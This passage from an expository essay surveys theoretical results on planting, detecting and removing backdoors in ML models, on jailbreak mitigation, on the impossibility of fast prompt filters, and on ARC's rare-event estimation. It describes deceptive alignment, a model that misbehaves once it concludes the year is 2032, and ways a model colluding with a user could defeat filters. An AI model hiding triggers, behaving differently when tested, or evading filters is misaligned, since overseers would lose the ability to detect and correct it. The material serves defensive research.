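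The attacker has to choose f before learning the trigger x*. Otherwise defence would fail even for very simple functions, such as those that output 1 on a single special input and 0 on all the others. An attacker who already knew x* could make it the special input of f and give f* a different one, in effect removing a backdoor instead of inserting one. Whichever way the coin fell, the defender would see a function with one special input, and an unrelated input on which the function outputs 0.

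### How rare a backdoor has to be

If the defender has unlimited computing power, the outcome depends on the VC dimension of F. This is the largest number d for which there are d inputs to which the functions in F can give all 2ᵈ combinations of answers. Christiano and colleagues prove that the defender's best guaranteed chance of winning is

max( ½, 1 − Θ(dε) )

where Θ hides a constant factor. Backdoors that change far fewer than one answer in d are therefore detectable, but more common ones may not be.

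Suppose a model sorts patients into 101 groups and classifies a drug as safe or unsafe for each group. Every combination of answers is possible, so d = 101. The attacker may change one answer in 100,000. The attacker chooses a distribution in which 100 of the groups are rare, each containing one patient in 100,000, and picks the honest answers for those groups at random.

The trigger is nearly always a patient from the common group, whose answer the attacker can't change without breaking the limit. One time in 1,000, the trigger comes from a rare group, and the attacker reverses the answer for that group. The defender can't tell whether the answer has been reversed and has to guess, so the defender's chance of winning is at most 99.95%. If the attacker may change one answer in 100, the rare groups can make up the whole distribution, and the defender can do no better than chance.

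The defender relearns the function from examples. With ε at one in 100,000, the defender runs the given model on 20,000 random patients. The chance that this sample includes anyone whose answer the attacker changed is at most 20%. The defender then uses a classical learning algorithm to predict the correct answer for the patient in question from these 20,000 answers. If the sample is uncorrupted, the prediction is wrong at most about 0.5% of the time. The defender repeats the procedure with new samples, takes a majority vote, and rejects the input if the vote differs from the model's answer. With enough repetitions, the defender wins at least about 98.5% of the time.

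For large neural networks, the VC dimension is usually at least comparable to the number of weights. For a model with 100 billion weights, the guarantee would therefore cover only backdoors that change far fewer than one answer in 100 billion. A trigger that must contain a 128-bit secret is much rarer than that, so a defender with unlimited time could catch it. But the classical learning algorithm takes exponential time.

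### Learning, obfuscation and decision trees

Some classes of functions are efficiently PAC learnable (for "probably approximately correct"), which means that an efficient algorithm can take random examples of any function in the class, from any distribution, and with high probability find a rule that is rarely wrong on new examples. For these classes, the defender can use such an algorithm in place of the exponential one, which makes the defence efficient as long as the attacker's ε is below some inverse polynomial.

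The converse fails, at least when all programs can query a random oracle. Christiano and colleagues give a class of random functions that no efficient algorithm can learn. Any two of these functions disagree on about half of all inputs, so the attacker can't find a backdoored function that stays within the limit, and the defender wins by accepting everything. Christiano and colleagues conjecture that one-way functions would give an example without the oracle.

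If one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation both exist, no efficient defender for the class of all polynomial-size circuits can do noticeably better than guessing. In the proof, the honest function f is an obfuscated pseudorandom function, and the backdoored function f* is an obfuscated program that differs from f only on the trigger, which is one of 2ⁿ possible inputs.

Once obfuscated, f and f* can't be told apart because neither can be told apart from a third program. This program gives the same answers as f, so obfuscation makes the two indistinguishable. But it stores its answer on x* separately and computes the others with a "punctured" key, one that works on every input except x*. Replacing the stored answer with its opposite turns the third program into f*. Nobody can notice that change either, because the correct answer looks like a random bit to anyone who has only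 the punctured key.

This theorem applies in Obfustopia. It does not settle whether circuits are defendable in Minicrypt, or in a version of Cryptomania without obfuscation.

Decision trees are much easier to defend. A decision tree asks about one input bit at a time, and each path of questions ends in a leaf that holds the answer. Suppose all trees in the class have at most 1,000 leaves, the inputs are uniformly random, and the attacker may change fewer than one answer in 10 billion. The defender can count how many different bits the tree asks about on the given input and reject the input if there are 17 or more.

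An honest tree rarely sets off this alarm. A random input reaches a particular leaf at depth 17 with probability 1/131,072, so even 1,000 such leaves account for less than 1% of inputs. For the same reason, the trigger's path in the honest tree has at most 16 questions at least 99% of the time. If its path in the backdoored tree were also that short, the two paths would involve at most 32 bits. The backdoor would then change the answer for every input that matches the trigger on those bits, which is at least one input in 4.3 billion and more than the attacker is allowed. The trigger's path in the backdoored tree must therefore be longer, and the defender wins at least 99% of the time after a single run of the tree.

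Christiano and colleagues call such a defence mechanistic, because it examines how the model arrives at its answer instead of relearning the function. They hope to find mechanistic defences for richer classes, but one natural defence for Boolean formulas, checking whether any gate receives an unusual combination of inputs, fails. Thomas Read found two formulas that differ on only one of the 2ⁿ inputs. Every gate in the altered formula receives each possible combination at least an eighth of the time, so no single gate looks suspicious on the trigger.

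### Detection without one-way functions

White-box detection becomes easier if one-way functions don't exist. Goldreich's theorem implies that an efficient test can then tell clean models from backdoored ones, provided that efficient programs produce both kinds and the two distributions are statistically far apart.

Such a test can work by inverting a program that tosses a coin, then runs honest training on heads and the attacker's training on tails. The program turns random bits, including the coin toss, into a model. If one-way functions don't exist, the overseer can work backwards from a given model to random bits that would have produced it, then use the coin toss in those bits to judge which training was used. The inversion has to return a typical choice of bits, but this is also possible without one-way functions. If an observer with unlimited time could name the right source 99% of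 the time, this test would be right about 98% of the time.

The test has several limitations. The overseer needs the attacker's program, though not the attacker's key or random choices. The overseer also needs a separate test for each attacker, so an attacker who switches to a new program may escape detection. Goldreich's theorem covers infinitely many sizes, but not necessarily all of them. Since the overseer has to invert an entire training run, the test may take polynomially more time than the training did, which could be impractical if the training cost billions of dollars.

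In Algorithmica the overseer doesn't need to know the attacker. Given an efficient test for misbehaviour, the overseer can search for a bad input, as with the pump program. Without such a test, the overseer can still play the defence game. An efficient algorithm for NP problems can find a small circuit that fits any set of examples. By a standard theorem in learning theory, such a circuit predicts well on new inputs if there are enough examples. All polynomial-size circuits would then be efficiently learnable and therefore efficiently defendable, and the same method would work against every attacker.

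In Heuristica and Pessiland, an efficient learner exists for functions drawn from a samplable distribution, but the learner may depend on that distribution. The defender would again need a different method for each attacker.

### Backdoors that no amount of computing can detect

The inversion test fails if clean and backdoored models have nearly the same distribution. Bogdanov and colleagues showed this can happen. Their theorem covers networks whose first layer is a fixed random matrix that compresses n input numbers into m numbers, where m is much smaller than n. The later layers can be deep and fully trained, but they must not stretch or shrink distances too much.

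Their backdoor works differently from the loan company's. The key turns any input into a quite different input for which the network gives almost the same output. An attacker could use this to make a harmful file look like a harmless one to a model that compares files. The backdoored and honest networks have a statistical distance of about

√(m/n)

up to a logarithmic factor. If the first layer compresses a million numbers to 100, this is about 1%, ignoring that factor and constants. No detector can have an advantage much larger than this, even with unlimited time and access to every weight. A simple test does nearly as well as the bound allows, because the squares of the weights in a backdoored first layer add up to slightly too little on average. The backdoor is therefore not undetectable in the strict cryptographic sense, which requires the advantage to shrink faster than any inverse polynomial.

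This limit on detection assumes nothing about computational hardness, so it holds in all of Impagliazzo's worlds. But it also means the backdoored network is hardly any worse than an honest one. Honest networks of this kind contain similar pairs of inputs too, because the random matrix compresses so much, but the malicious trainer knows where some of them are.

The danger therefore depends on whether anyone besides the trainer can find these pairs, and the answer differs between worlds. In Algorithmica and Heuristica, the overseer could find them in nearly all of these networks, whether or not the networks were trained honestly. In Pessiland, the overseer could invert the trainer's program and recover a working key. The trainer's knowledge can stay exclusive only if one-way functions exist, and the proof that it does assumes that certain lattice problems are hard. Under that assumption, the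 key gives an advantage that grows exponentially with n/m.

In a small experiment with 100 inputs and 10 outputs, Bogdanov and colleagues planted a pair of inputs whose outputs differed by about 10⁻¹⁰, while the best pair that three other algorithms found differed by 0.03. But the backdoor was much stronger than their statistical theorem allows at that size, so an observer with unlimited time could have detected it. The theorem also doesn't apply to today's language models, because they don't have a fixed random first layer.

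### Malicious designers and ordinary training

All these results concern backdoors that someone plants on purpose. Many alignment researchers worry more about deceptive alignment, in which a model learns during ordinary training to cooperate only when it detects signs that it is being trained. This can happen without anyone planning it, and gradient descent, the usual training method, involves no secret key. One could therefore object that cryptographic constructions tell us little about the models that training produces.

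Christiano and colleagues study backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment, but consider it unlikely that ordinary training would produce anything like their obfuscated circuits. They find it much more plausible that a trained model would be obfuscated in the informal sense of being very hard to understand. The overseer may also have access to the whole training process and its data, which the defender in their game lacks. In their construction, a defender who had the original key of the pseudorandom function could easily spot the trigger.

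The analogy can also make defence look easier than it is. In the game, the trigger is random, but a deceptive model need not misbehave on random inputs. Relearning the function is a doubtful defence against such a model, since a similar learning process produced it. Mechanistic defences may carry over better. If a defender could recognise the mechanism by which a model detects that it is in training, it would matter little whether a person or gradient descent had put it there.

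One reply to this objection is that a worst-case guarantee must cover both malicious design and ordinary training. An overseer who has only the weights doesn't know whether a malicious designer was involved, so a detector guaranteed to catch every backdoor must also catch the cryptographic ones. The theorems show that no detector can meet this guarantee if the relevant problems are hard. They don't rule out a weaker guarantee for models from ordinary training, but the overseer would then need good evidence that the training was ordinary. That evidence could be hard to get if an AI system wrote the training code.

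How much this matters depends on how adversarial alignment turns out to be. In a talk in October 2025, Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, described two possible worlds, modelled on Impagliazzo's five. Edmund Lau wrote up the talk in *Bringing More Expertise to Bear on Alignment*. In "Adversaria", training produces capable systems that exploit any gap between what people specified and what they meant, so a defence has to withstand the worst case. In "Basinland", alignment is hard but nobody is working against the overseer. Training has good regions, and a model that starts near one will move into it with help from automated methods, even if each method is imperfect.

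The theorems about undetectable backdoors are much more worrying in Adversaria than in Basinland, where a detector that works on ordinary trained models might be good enough even if cryptographic backdoors are possible in principle. Irving doesn't know which world we are in, and according to the write-up, we could be in Basinland without knowing it.

Irving's worlds also differ from Impagliazzo's in whether people can influence which one we end up in. Whether one-way functions exist is a mathematical fact, but *Bringing More Expertise to Bear on Alignment* suggests that how people train and deploy AI may help determine whether we end up in Adversaria or Basinland.

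## Repairing a model or filtering its inputs without finding the fault

A backdoor that no efficient test can detect may still be easy to remove, and the overseer doesn't need to know whether the model had one. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, compare such removal to washing one's hands, which gets rid of germs that nobody can see and does no harm if there are none.

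### Asking about other inputs

Their method relies on random self-reducibility, an idea from the 1980s. A function has this property if one can compute its value on any input from its values on random inputs. The overseer can then query the model on random inputs instead of the input that matters, where an attacker may have tampered with the answer.

Suppose the right answer for two numbers a and b, each from 0 to 100, is 3a + 5b modulo 101. The overseer knows the rule has this linear form but doesn't know the weights are 3 and 5. A company supplies a model that follows the rule on 95% of inputs. The model also has a backdoor that makes it answer 0 for (10, 20), where the right answer is 29.

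To get the answer for (10, 20), the overseer picks a random pair, say (40, 7), and adds it to the input, which gives (50, 27). The model answers 54 for (40, 7) and 83 for (50, 27). Because the rule is linear, the answer for (10, 20) is 83 − 54 = 29.

Whatever input the attacker chose, each of the two questions is by itself a uniformly random pair, so the model answers each one wrong 5% of the time and gets both right at least 90% of the time. If the overseer repeats this with 15 random pairs and takes the most common result, the chance of a wrong answer is at most about 1 in 30,000.

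Randomised smoothing, a popular defence, also takes a majority vote over several of the model's answers, but the queries are slightly altered copies of the original input. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that an attacker can defeat it by corrupting the model's answers on every input close to the original, which hardly affects overall accuracy. In the linear example, the overseer's queries are spread over the whole input space, so an attacker would have to make the model visibly inaccurate to defeat the vote.

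With only two weights, the overseer could work out the rule from a few trusted examples and throw the model away. Repair is more useful when there are many weights and some of the examples are wrong. If the inputs and weights are bits, learning the rule from random examples with errors is the learning parity with noise (LPN) problem. Goldwasser and colleagues note that if LPN is hard, learning such a rule from noisy examples is infeasible, but learning it by querying a mostly correct model is easy. The repair works in all of Impagliazzo's worlds, but for rules of this kind it has a large advantage over retraining only if LPN is hard, which requires that one-way functions exist.

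### Real numbers, polynomials and decision trees

If the inputs are real numbers from a limited range, adding a random amount may take them outside that range. Goldwasser and colleagues instead draw a line from the input through a random point, then choose a second point on the line so that it is also uniformly distributed over the whole input space. The model's answers at these two points determine what a linear rule must give at the original input.

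Suppose the two points are at distances 8 and 10 from the input, and the model outputs 21 and 25. The output rises by 2 per unit of distance, so at distance 0 it should be 5. If the outputs were 21.1 and 24.9 instead, the result would be 5.9, so errors of 0.1 can grow to 0.9. For an input of n numbers, errors grow roughly in proportion to n, because random points in many dimensions tend to be near the edge of the input space and at similar distances from the input.

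The theorem therefore requires at least 99% of the model's answers to be within δ/(20n) of the linear rule's answers. For every input, including one the attacker chose, the repaired answer is then within δ of the rule's answer, except with negligible probability. The repair itself needs no trusted examples, and the number of queries doesn't depend on n, whereas learning the rule from scratch would take at least on the order of n examples.

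The same method works for polynomials of degree d, with d + 1 points on the line. The number of queries grows only in proportion to d, but errors can grow by a factor on the order of

(nd²)ᵈ

For 100 inputs and degree 3, that is about 700 million. Some growth of this kind is unavoidable if the overseer wants the true polynomial's value. When d is even and the dimension is high, the polynomial (1 − Σxᵢ²)^(d/2) is close to 0 on almost all of the unit ball but equals 1 at the centre. A model that always answers 0 would therefore look accurate but be completely wrong at the centre.

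Goldwasser and colleagues can repair the whole model at once for some functions from n bits to yes or no. Every function of this type is a weighted sum of parities, and their method works when each weight is either zero or at least τ in size, as in shallow decision trees. The overseer queries the suspect model to find which parities have large weights, then estimates those weights from trusted examples. If the model is accurate enough, the attacker can shift each weight by at most τ/3, which is too little to change which parities the overseer finds. The repaired model then depends almost entirely on the trusted examples.

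For decision trees of depth log n, this repair takes polynomial time, while the standard learning algorithm takes about n^log n steps, or 2¹⁰⁰ for 1,024 input bits. But for inputs of that length, the theorem applies only if the suspect model is wrong on at most about one input in 38 million. An overseer would need tens of millions of trusted examples to check that the error rate is this low.

### What the repair guarantees

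Goldwasser and colleagues call a repair secure if its result is practically the same whichever sufficiently accurate model the overseer starts with. The repaired model may still make mistakes, but the attacker has almost no influence over them. In the versions that work with real numbers, "practically the same" means within the margin δ, so the attacker may still be able to shift an answer within that margin.

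The overseer can test the model's accuracy on random examples, but usually has to assume that the task has the right structure. The theorems require inputs to be uniformly distributed and the right answers to nearly follow a linear rule, a polynomial or one of the other covered forms, which seriously limits their use. Goldwasser and colleagues cite a theorem by Vitaly Feldman which implies that, if inputs may follow any distribution, querying the model cannot in general make learning much easier than it is from random examples. Queries don't help with patternless functions either, because each answer reveals nothing about the others.

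It is an open question whether realistic tasks have suitable structure. A loan decision might approximately follow a linear rule, but it is hard to see how an overseer could use the answers to random questions to reconstruct a good answer to a question in English.

### Flagging a bad input or answering it anyway

In the linear example, the overseer could also compare the repaired answer, 29, with the model's answer, 0, and conclude that the model's answer to this input was wrong. In *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning*, Gluch and Goldwasser (2025) ask when a way of answering bad inputs correctly also provides a way of detecting them.

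They assume that the trainer is honest and that the attacker only chooses inputs, as in a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's safety training. The defender trains a model and shows it to the attacker, who sends back a batch of inputs. In detection, the defender must flag the batch unless the model answers nearly all of it correctly. In mitigation, the defender may compute new answers and must flag the batch only if too many of those are wrong. Neither defence may flag more than a small share of ordinary batches.

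For classification tasks where each input has exactly one right answer, detection is possible whenever mitigation is, and vice versa. A defender who can detect bad batches can mitigate by returning the model's answers together with the flag. To detect bad batches, a defender who can mitigate computes new answers and flags the batch if they differ from the model's on more than a small share of inputs. This works because both sets of answers are nearly all right on ordinary inputs, so they differ little, but they must differ more when the model is often wrong and the new answers are right.

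The second conversion raises the permitted error rate from ε to 7ε, but it needs no hardness assumption, so the equivalence holds whichever complexity assumptions are true. Gluch and Goldwasser do not extend the equivalence to malicious trainers.

The comparison fails for models that generate text, because two good essays on the same question may not have a sentence in common. Gluch and Goldwasser construct an artificial text-generation task for which mitigation is possible but detection is not. Its questions are divided into levels of difficulty. A model needs more training examples to answer questions at higher levels, which almost never come up in ordinary use. Half the questions are encrypted, and the model can answer them without decrypting them.

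An attacker with only a few examples can find a question slightly too hard for the model and send it encrypted. No efficient detector can distinguish it from an easy encrypted question. The mitigating defender instead collects fresh examples, uses them to improve the model until it can handle any question the attacker could produce, and answers every question. If the model was trained on K examples, this takes on the order of √K more, so a model trained on a million examples would need a thousand more, up to a constant factor.

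The construction uses three cryptographic tools. Fully homomorphic encryption allows computation on encrypted data, and the identity-based version used here also lets the attacker check where the model fails. Short zero-knowledge proofs show how hard a question is without revealing the examples behind it. Strongly unforgeable signatures prevent anyone from inventing extra examples.

Homomorphic encryption of this kind implies public-key encryption, so the construction works only in Cryptomania. Without these tools the proof would fail, but detection and mitigation would not necessarily be equivalent for generated text, since a question could still have many good answers. If one-way functions didn't exist, the overseer would at least have an efficient test for each known attacker's questions, by Goldreich's theorem, because those questions differ so much from ordinary ones.

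### Attacks that fool every comparable model

Mitigation succeeds in that task because the defender can switch to a slightly better model. Switching would not help against what Głuch and colleagues call transferable attacks, whose inputs look like ordinary data and cause errors in every model that a defender with given resources could train. An overseer who used one such model to check another's answers could not rely on the checking model to be right.

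They prove that every classification task has at least one of the following:

- An adversarial defence, which is a way to train a model and flag inputs so that an attacker's inputs are either answered mostly correctly or flagged.
- A watermark in the model itself. The owner keeps a set of ordinary-looking questions that anyone using a copy of the model will get wrong, but that someone who trained a new model with the owner's resources could answer.
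- A transferable attack.

Roughly, if there is no defence, an attacker can find ordinary-looking questions that a given model gets wrong. If someone who trained a new model could answer them, the questions work as a watermark, because mistakes on them suggest that a model is a copy. If nobody with comparable resources could answer them, they are a transferable attack. The full proof must also account for how much computation each side can use.

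From this, Głuch and colleagues derive the rule of thumb that if the attacker can run T steps of computation, about T² steps are enough to build a defence whenever one exists under their assumptions. This is of little use against a well-equipped attacker. One modern graphics processor performs about 10²⁰ operations in a day. Against an attacker who uses that many, the defender would need about 10⁴⁰, which would take a million such processors some 300 billion years.

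The alternatives can overlap. Every task with bounded VC dimension has a defence, even against attackers with unlimited computing power, and some of these tasks also allow watermarks, but no task with bounded VC dimension has a transferable attack.

The three-way theorem needs no hardness assumption, but the existence of transferable attacks depends on one. Głuch and colleagues construct such an attack using fully homomorphic encryption, so their example requires Cryptomania. They also prove that any task with a transferable attack yields a cryptographic primitive. Goldreich's theorem suggests why. The attacker's inputs must differ substantially from ordinary data for good models to fail on them, yet efficient tests cannot tell the two apart. In Algorithmica, Heuristica and Pessiland, every task should therefore have a defence or a watermark, provided that efficient programs can produce both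 the data and the attacker's inputs.

### Filters that are faster than the model

Companies often put a filter in front of a language model to reject harmful prompts. A filter usually takes much less compute to run than the model, and building one doesn't require access to the model's weights. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025), Ball, Gluch and colleagues prove that no method of building such filters can work for every model.

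In their setting, the filter's designer may query the model while training the filter, but the finished filter cannot use the model's weights. It has to let through nearly all prompts from some sufficiently varied source of harmless ones. They prove that for any such source, there are a model and a source of harmful prompts for which no filter significantly faster than the model works. The harmful prompts are computationally indistinguishable from the harmless ones to any filter that fast.

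The theorem assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. These puzzles are quick to make but take a chosen amount of computation to solve. Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and David Wagner proposed the standard example in 1996. The solver has to square a number, say, a billion times, keeping only the remainder modulo the product of two large secret primes after each step. Someone who knows the primes can take a shortcut. Everyone else apparently has to do the squarings one after another, so extra processors don't help.

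Anyone who could factor the product could also take the shortcut, so this example works only if factoring is hard, which would mean we live in Cryptomania. Time-lock puzzles of any design need one-way functions if their solving time can be an arbitrarily large polynomial. Without one-way functions, anyone could find the solution early, as Gauss does with Professor Grouse's problems in Pessiland.

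If time-lock puzzles didn't exist, the proof would fail, but fast filters still wouldn't be guaranteed to work in general. The time hierarchy theorem, which needs no unproved assumption, shows that some problems solvable in n³ steps have no deterministic algorithm that takes only n² steps. A model's behaviour could depend on such a problem, and then no filter limited to n² steps could predict that behaviour on every prompt. However, an attacker might not be able to find the prompts on which the filter fails.

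Ball and colleagues also prove versions in which the model cooperates with the malicious user. If the two share a secret key, one-way functions are enough to defeat every polynomial-time filter, even one much slower than the model, so this version holds in Minicrypt as well as Cryptomania. If the user knows only the model's public key, the theorem requires public-key encryption.

A filter can also examine the model's answers. Ball and colleagues prove that such a filter can fail too, even with more computing time than the model, again assuming that time-lock puzzles exist. But their proof uses a measure of harm that no efficient filter can evaluate. The result may be relevant to a business plan whose consequences nobody can foresee, but it does not apply to harms that are easy to recognise in the text.

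A filter could also rewrite prompts instead of rejecting them. Ball and colleagues show that this fails if the filter can make only certain kinds of edits and some watermark survives all of them. A filter that rewrites prompts more thoroughly might still work, as long as it preserves what harmless users meant.

### Stronger filters and access to the weights

Ball and colleagues acknowledge that the model in the main theorem is contrived. They argue that flaws which look artificial in theory have led to real attacks before, and cite a 2016 theft of more than $60 million from contracts on the Ethereum blockchain. That is a good reason not to treat a filter as a guarantee, but it is little evidence of how often filters fail on the models people use today.

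The main theorem also doesn't rule out a filter that takes as long to run as the model. Ball and colleagues doubt that such a filter would help, because someone would have to align it, and an overseer with a trustworthy system of similar ability could use that system instead of the model. But the theorem limits only the filter's running time, not its ability. An overseer might have a less capable model that is trustworthy, and could let it spend as much computation on each prompt as the stronger model does. The theorem allows for this possibility without showing that it would work.

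Extra computing time would not help against a model that shares a secret key with a malicious user. The model must store the key or be able to compute it, so an overseer with access to the weights might find it. Ball and colleagues' theorems do not cover such an overseer. But in Obfustopia, the model's developer could try to hide the key by obfuscating the weights.

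## Explaining a model's behaviour from its internals

An overseer who can read a model's weights might learn about behaviour too rare for any test to reveal. Suppose a model does something catastrophic on one input in 10¹⁸. A billion random tests would almost certainly miss it. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that Christiano founded, works on methods that do better than random testing. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) describes a case where the catastrophe happens only when three conditions hold at once, each with a probability of one in a million. An overseer who can see from the weights that the conditions are independent can estimate each probability separately and multiply them, which takes about three million tests instead of 10¹⁸.

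Such rare events matter because circumstances change. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives the example of a model that behaves well until it concludes that the year is 2032. Testers could forge news articles from 2032, but a capable model might notice inconsistencies in them. The part of the model that checks the year is already in its weights during testing.

Ideally, the overseer would get a certificate that the model never misbehaves. A reliable estimate that it almost never does would be the next best thing.

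### Checking networks and finding circuits

A certificate that a network never behaves in a certain way is hard to get, even for simple networks. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) studies networks of ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. The paper proves that it is NP-complete to decide whether some input to such a network meets a given list of linear conditions on the network's inputs and outputs. If the conditions describe a bad behaviour, the claim that no input triggers it is therefore a coNP claim, like the claim that the pump program is always safe.

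The proof turns a Boolean formula into a network. For the clause "a or b or not c", one ReLU unit is enough to compute

y = 1 − max(0, 1 − (a + b + (1 − c)))

which is 1 if the clause is true and 0 if it is false. The network adds up these values for all the clauses, so its output equals the number of clauses exactly when the input satisfies the whole formula. (Some extra units keep the inputs close to 0 or 1.) Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, repaired some gaps in the proof and showed that the problem is NP-hard even for networks with one hidden layer and one output.

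These are worst-case results, and Katz and colleagues still verified some useful networks. They studied 45 networks, each with 300 ReLU units, from a prototype collision-avoidance system for drones. Each unit is either on or off, giving up to 2³⁰⁰ cases, but their program could skip most of them. It proved, for example, that a network always reports "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is far enough away. Current language models are many millions of times larger, and nobody can write "dangerous advice" as a list of linear conditions.

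Many interpretability researchers look for a small group of neurons that produces a given behaviour by itself. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, call such a group a sufficient circuit. Deciding whether a network has one with at most u neurons is NP-complete if the circuit only has to match the network's output on one given input. If it has to match on every input, the problem is complete for the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, which also contains circuit minimisation. Finding sufficient circuits remains hard in shallow networks, and counting them is harder still.

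An easier task is to find a circuit of any size that is sufficient for one input, along with one neuron that the circuit needs. One can switch off neurons one at a time until the output changes. The neurons that were on just before the change form the circuit, and the last one switched off is the neuron it needs. But the circuit may contain many useless neurons and may fail on other inputs, so it does not certify that the model is safe. Adolfi and colleagues think popular automated methods find circuits of roughly this kind, which would explain why these circuits often look right on the tested inputs but turn out to be wrong on others.

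If P = NP, all these decision problems become easy, and the overseer could search a network for bad inputs in the same way as the pump program.

In Heuristica, the overseer could do the NP tasks for nearly all the networks a given training program produces. Finding small circuits that work on every input might still be infeasible, because it is a problem at the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. In the other worlds there is no general guarantee, though the networks people actually train may still be easier than the worst case.

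### The no-coincidence conjecture

Before looking for an explanation of a network's behaviour, we would like to know that one exists. The mathematician Timothy Gowers has argued that outrageous coincidences in mathematics always have a reason. If 11% of the digits of π were threes, for example, there should be an explanation, even if it falls short of a proof. The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025) turns this idea into a precise conjecture about circuits.

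The conjecture concerns reversible circuits, whose gates can all run backwards, so that different inputs always give different outputs. Let C be a reversible circuit that maps 3n bits to 3n bits. The surprising property is that C never maps an input ending in n zeros to an output ending in n zeros.

To see how surprising this is, suppose C behaves like a random permutation. There are 2²ⁿ inputs that end in n zeros, and each is a hit with probability 2⁻ⁿ, so we should expect about 2ⁿ hits. The chance of none at all is roughly

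(1 − 2⁻ⁿ)^(2²ⁿ) ≈ e^(−2ⁿ)

For n = 10, that is about 1 in 10⁴⁴⁵. Some circuits have no hits for an obvious reason. For example, a circuit that flips every bit turns an input ending in zeros into an output ending in ones.

The conjecture states that there is a polynomial-time verifier V, which receives a circuit C and a string π, the proposed explanation, such that:

- For every circuit C with no hits, there is a π of polynomial length that makes V accept.
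- For 99% of random reversible circuits, no π makes V accept.

A random circuit here could have n² layers of n gates, with each gate chosen uniformly at random from the 40,320 reversible operations on three bits.

ARC first considered a simpler property, that a circuit outputs 1 on every input. A verifier could test for this without any explanation by trying a few random inputs. That doesn't work for finding hits, because they are too rare. When n = 100, a typical circuit has about 2¹⁰⁰ hits, but only one in 2¹⁰⁰ of the inputs that end in zeros is a hit.

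### Why the conjecture asks for less than NP = coNP

One hit is enough to refute the claim that C has no hits, so this is a coNP claim. If NP = coNP, the claim has a short certificate whenever it is true and none when it is false. V could simply check the certificate. It would then accept only circuits without hits, and these make up far less than 1% of random circuits. (Dunbar and Aaronson (2025), in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, cite a proof that the outputs of random reversible circuits are nearly independent. By a standard inequality, the share of circuits without hits is then at most about 2⁻ⁿ.)

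Conversely, a verifier that accepted every circuit without hits and no others would prove that NP = coNP. From any Boolean circuit D, one can build a reversible circuit that takes three blocks of n bits, x, y and z, and flips every bit of z unless D(x) = 1. An input with z = 0 is then a hit exactly when D(x) = 1, so the new circuit has no hits exactly when D never outputs 1. A certificate that the new circuit has no hits would therefore also certify that D never outputs 1, and deciding whether a circuit never outputs 1 is coNP-complete.

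ARC's conjecture lets the verifier V wrongly accept some circuits. Suppose a circuit leaves its first n bits unchanged and scrambles the other 2n with no visible pattern. A hit is an input ending in n zeros whose output also ends in n zeros. Only 2ⁿ different inputs to the scrambled part end in n zeros, so we should expect about one hit, and the chance of none is about 37%. V has to accept every such circuit without hits. If nobody can give a reason that separates these circuits from the other 63%, V has to accept those too. The conjecture allows this because a random circuit almost never leaves a third of its bits unchanged. An accepted explanation therefore shows that having no hits would not be an outrageous coincidence, but it does not prove that there are none.

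The conjecture is true in Algorithmica, where V can work without the explanation. In the other worlds, nobody knows whether it is true. ARC suspects that, if the conjecture is true, the standard axioms of mathematics cannot prove it, because no proof could rule out that some patternless circuit has no hits by chance. The main argument for the conjecture is the analogy with mathematics, and ARC reports that some researchers share this intuition and others do not.

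Dunbar and Aaronson propose a version of the conjecture for neural networks. They show that wide, deep networks with random weights give nearly independent outputs if the activation function averages to zero over a bell curve. Tanh meets this condition, as does ReLU after subtracting a constant. Ordinary ReLU does not, and its outputs for different inputs grow more alike with each layer. The surprising property in their version is that no input from a given set makes all the outputs negative. They write that if the conjecture is false, we should expect to find inscrutable circuits inside AI models.

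### Matching the accuracy of sampling

ARC also wants explanations to be useful. It has in mind strings that an algorithm can use to estimate what a model does. These strings may be as large as the model and just as incomprehensible to people.

The matching sampling principle sets a standard for estimating a model's average output from its weights. Averaging the model's outputs on 1/ε² random inputs gives an estimate with expected squared error ε² times the variance of the output. The principle is that, for every architecture, there is an estimator that does at least as well in the same time, up to a constant factor. The estimator receives the weights and an explanation about as long as the weights. The explanation could otherwise just state the answer, so the estimator has to answer randomly chosen questions about the model and is judged on its average error.

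The estimator must also be "mechanistic", a term ARC has not formally defined. Roughly, it cannot treat the inputs it has checked as representative of the rest. Suppose a rough analysis predicts an average output of 0, but the model outputs 1 on all 100 inputs that the estimator tries. Sampling would give an estimate of 1. Without an explanation for the pattern, a mechanistic estimator must give 100/2ⁿ, where 2ⁿ is the number of possible inputs. This rule prevents a model from getting a good estimate just by behaving well when tested, though the estimate it gives here seems perverse.

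Michael Winer's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Alignment Research Center, 2026) describes an average-case form of the principle, which requires good estimates only on random instances of each architecture. ARC has estimators that are competitive with sampling for several such problems, including estimating how often a random input satisfies a random Boolean formula.

The most developed example is a method for networks with random weights. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, estimate a network's average output over inputs drawn from a bell curve without running any inputs through it. They start with the means and correlations of the inputs and calculate how each layer changes them. For more accuracy, they also track cumulants, higher-order statistics that measure departures from a bell curve. For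 a network of width n and fixed depth, they prove that the method reaches a squared error of ε² in time proportional to n/ε², compared with n²/ε² for sampling. The proof covers polynomial activation functions and values of ε² no larger than about 1/n².

In experiments with ReLU networks of width 256, the best versions beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight hidden layers, versions that tracked cumulants up to the fourth order did worse than sampling.

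The method is especially good at estimating the probability of rare events. Wu and colleagues used it to estimate how often an output would cross a high threshold, with about as much computation as drawing 5,695 samples. For events with a probability of around one in 570,000, the error was under 30%, while sampling with the same computation would nearly always have given an estimate of zero.

All of this applies to models with random weights. Trained models contain structure that the estimator would need to account for, and for them the evidence so far favours ordinary testing. Hilton describes experiments on small trained language models with one to four layers, where the rare event was the model choosing a particular word, such as "tree", as its top prediction for the next word. A method that used the model's internals beat plain sampling, but importance sampling, which draws inputs that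 make the event more likely and then corrects for this, did better still.

### The resemblance to P and BPP

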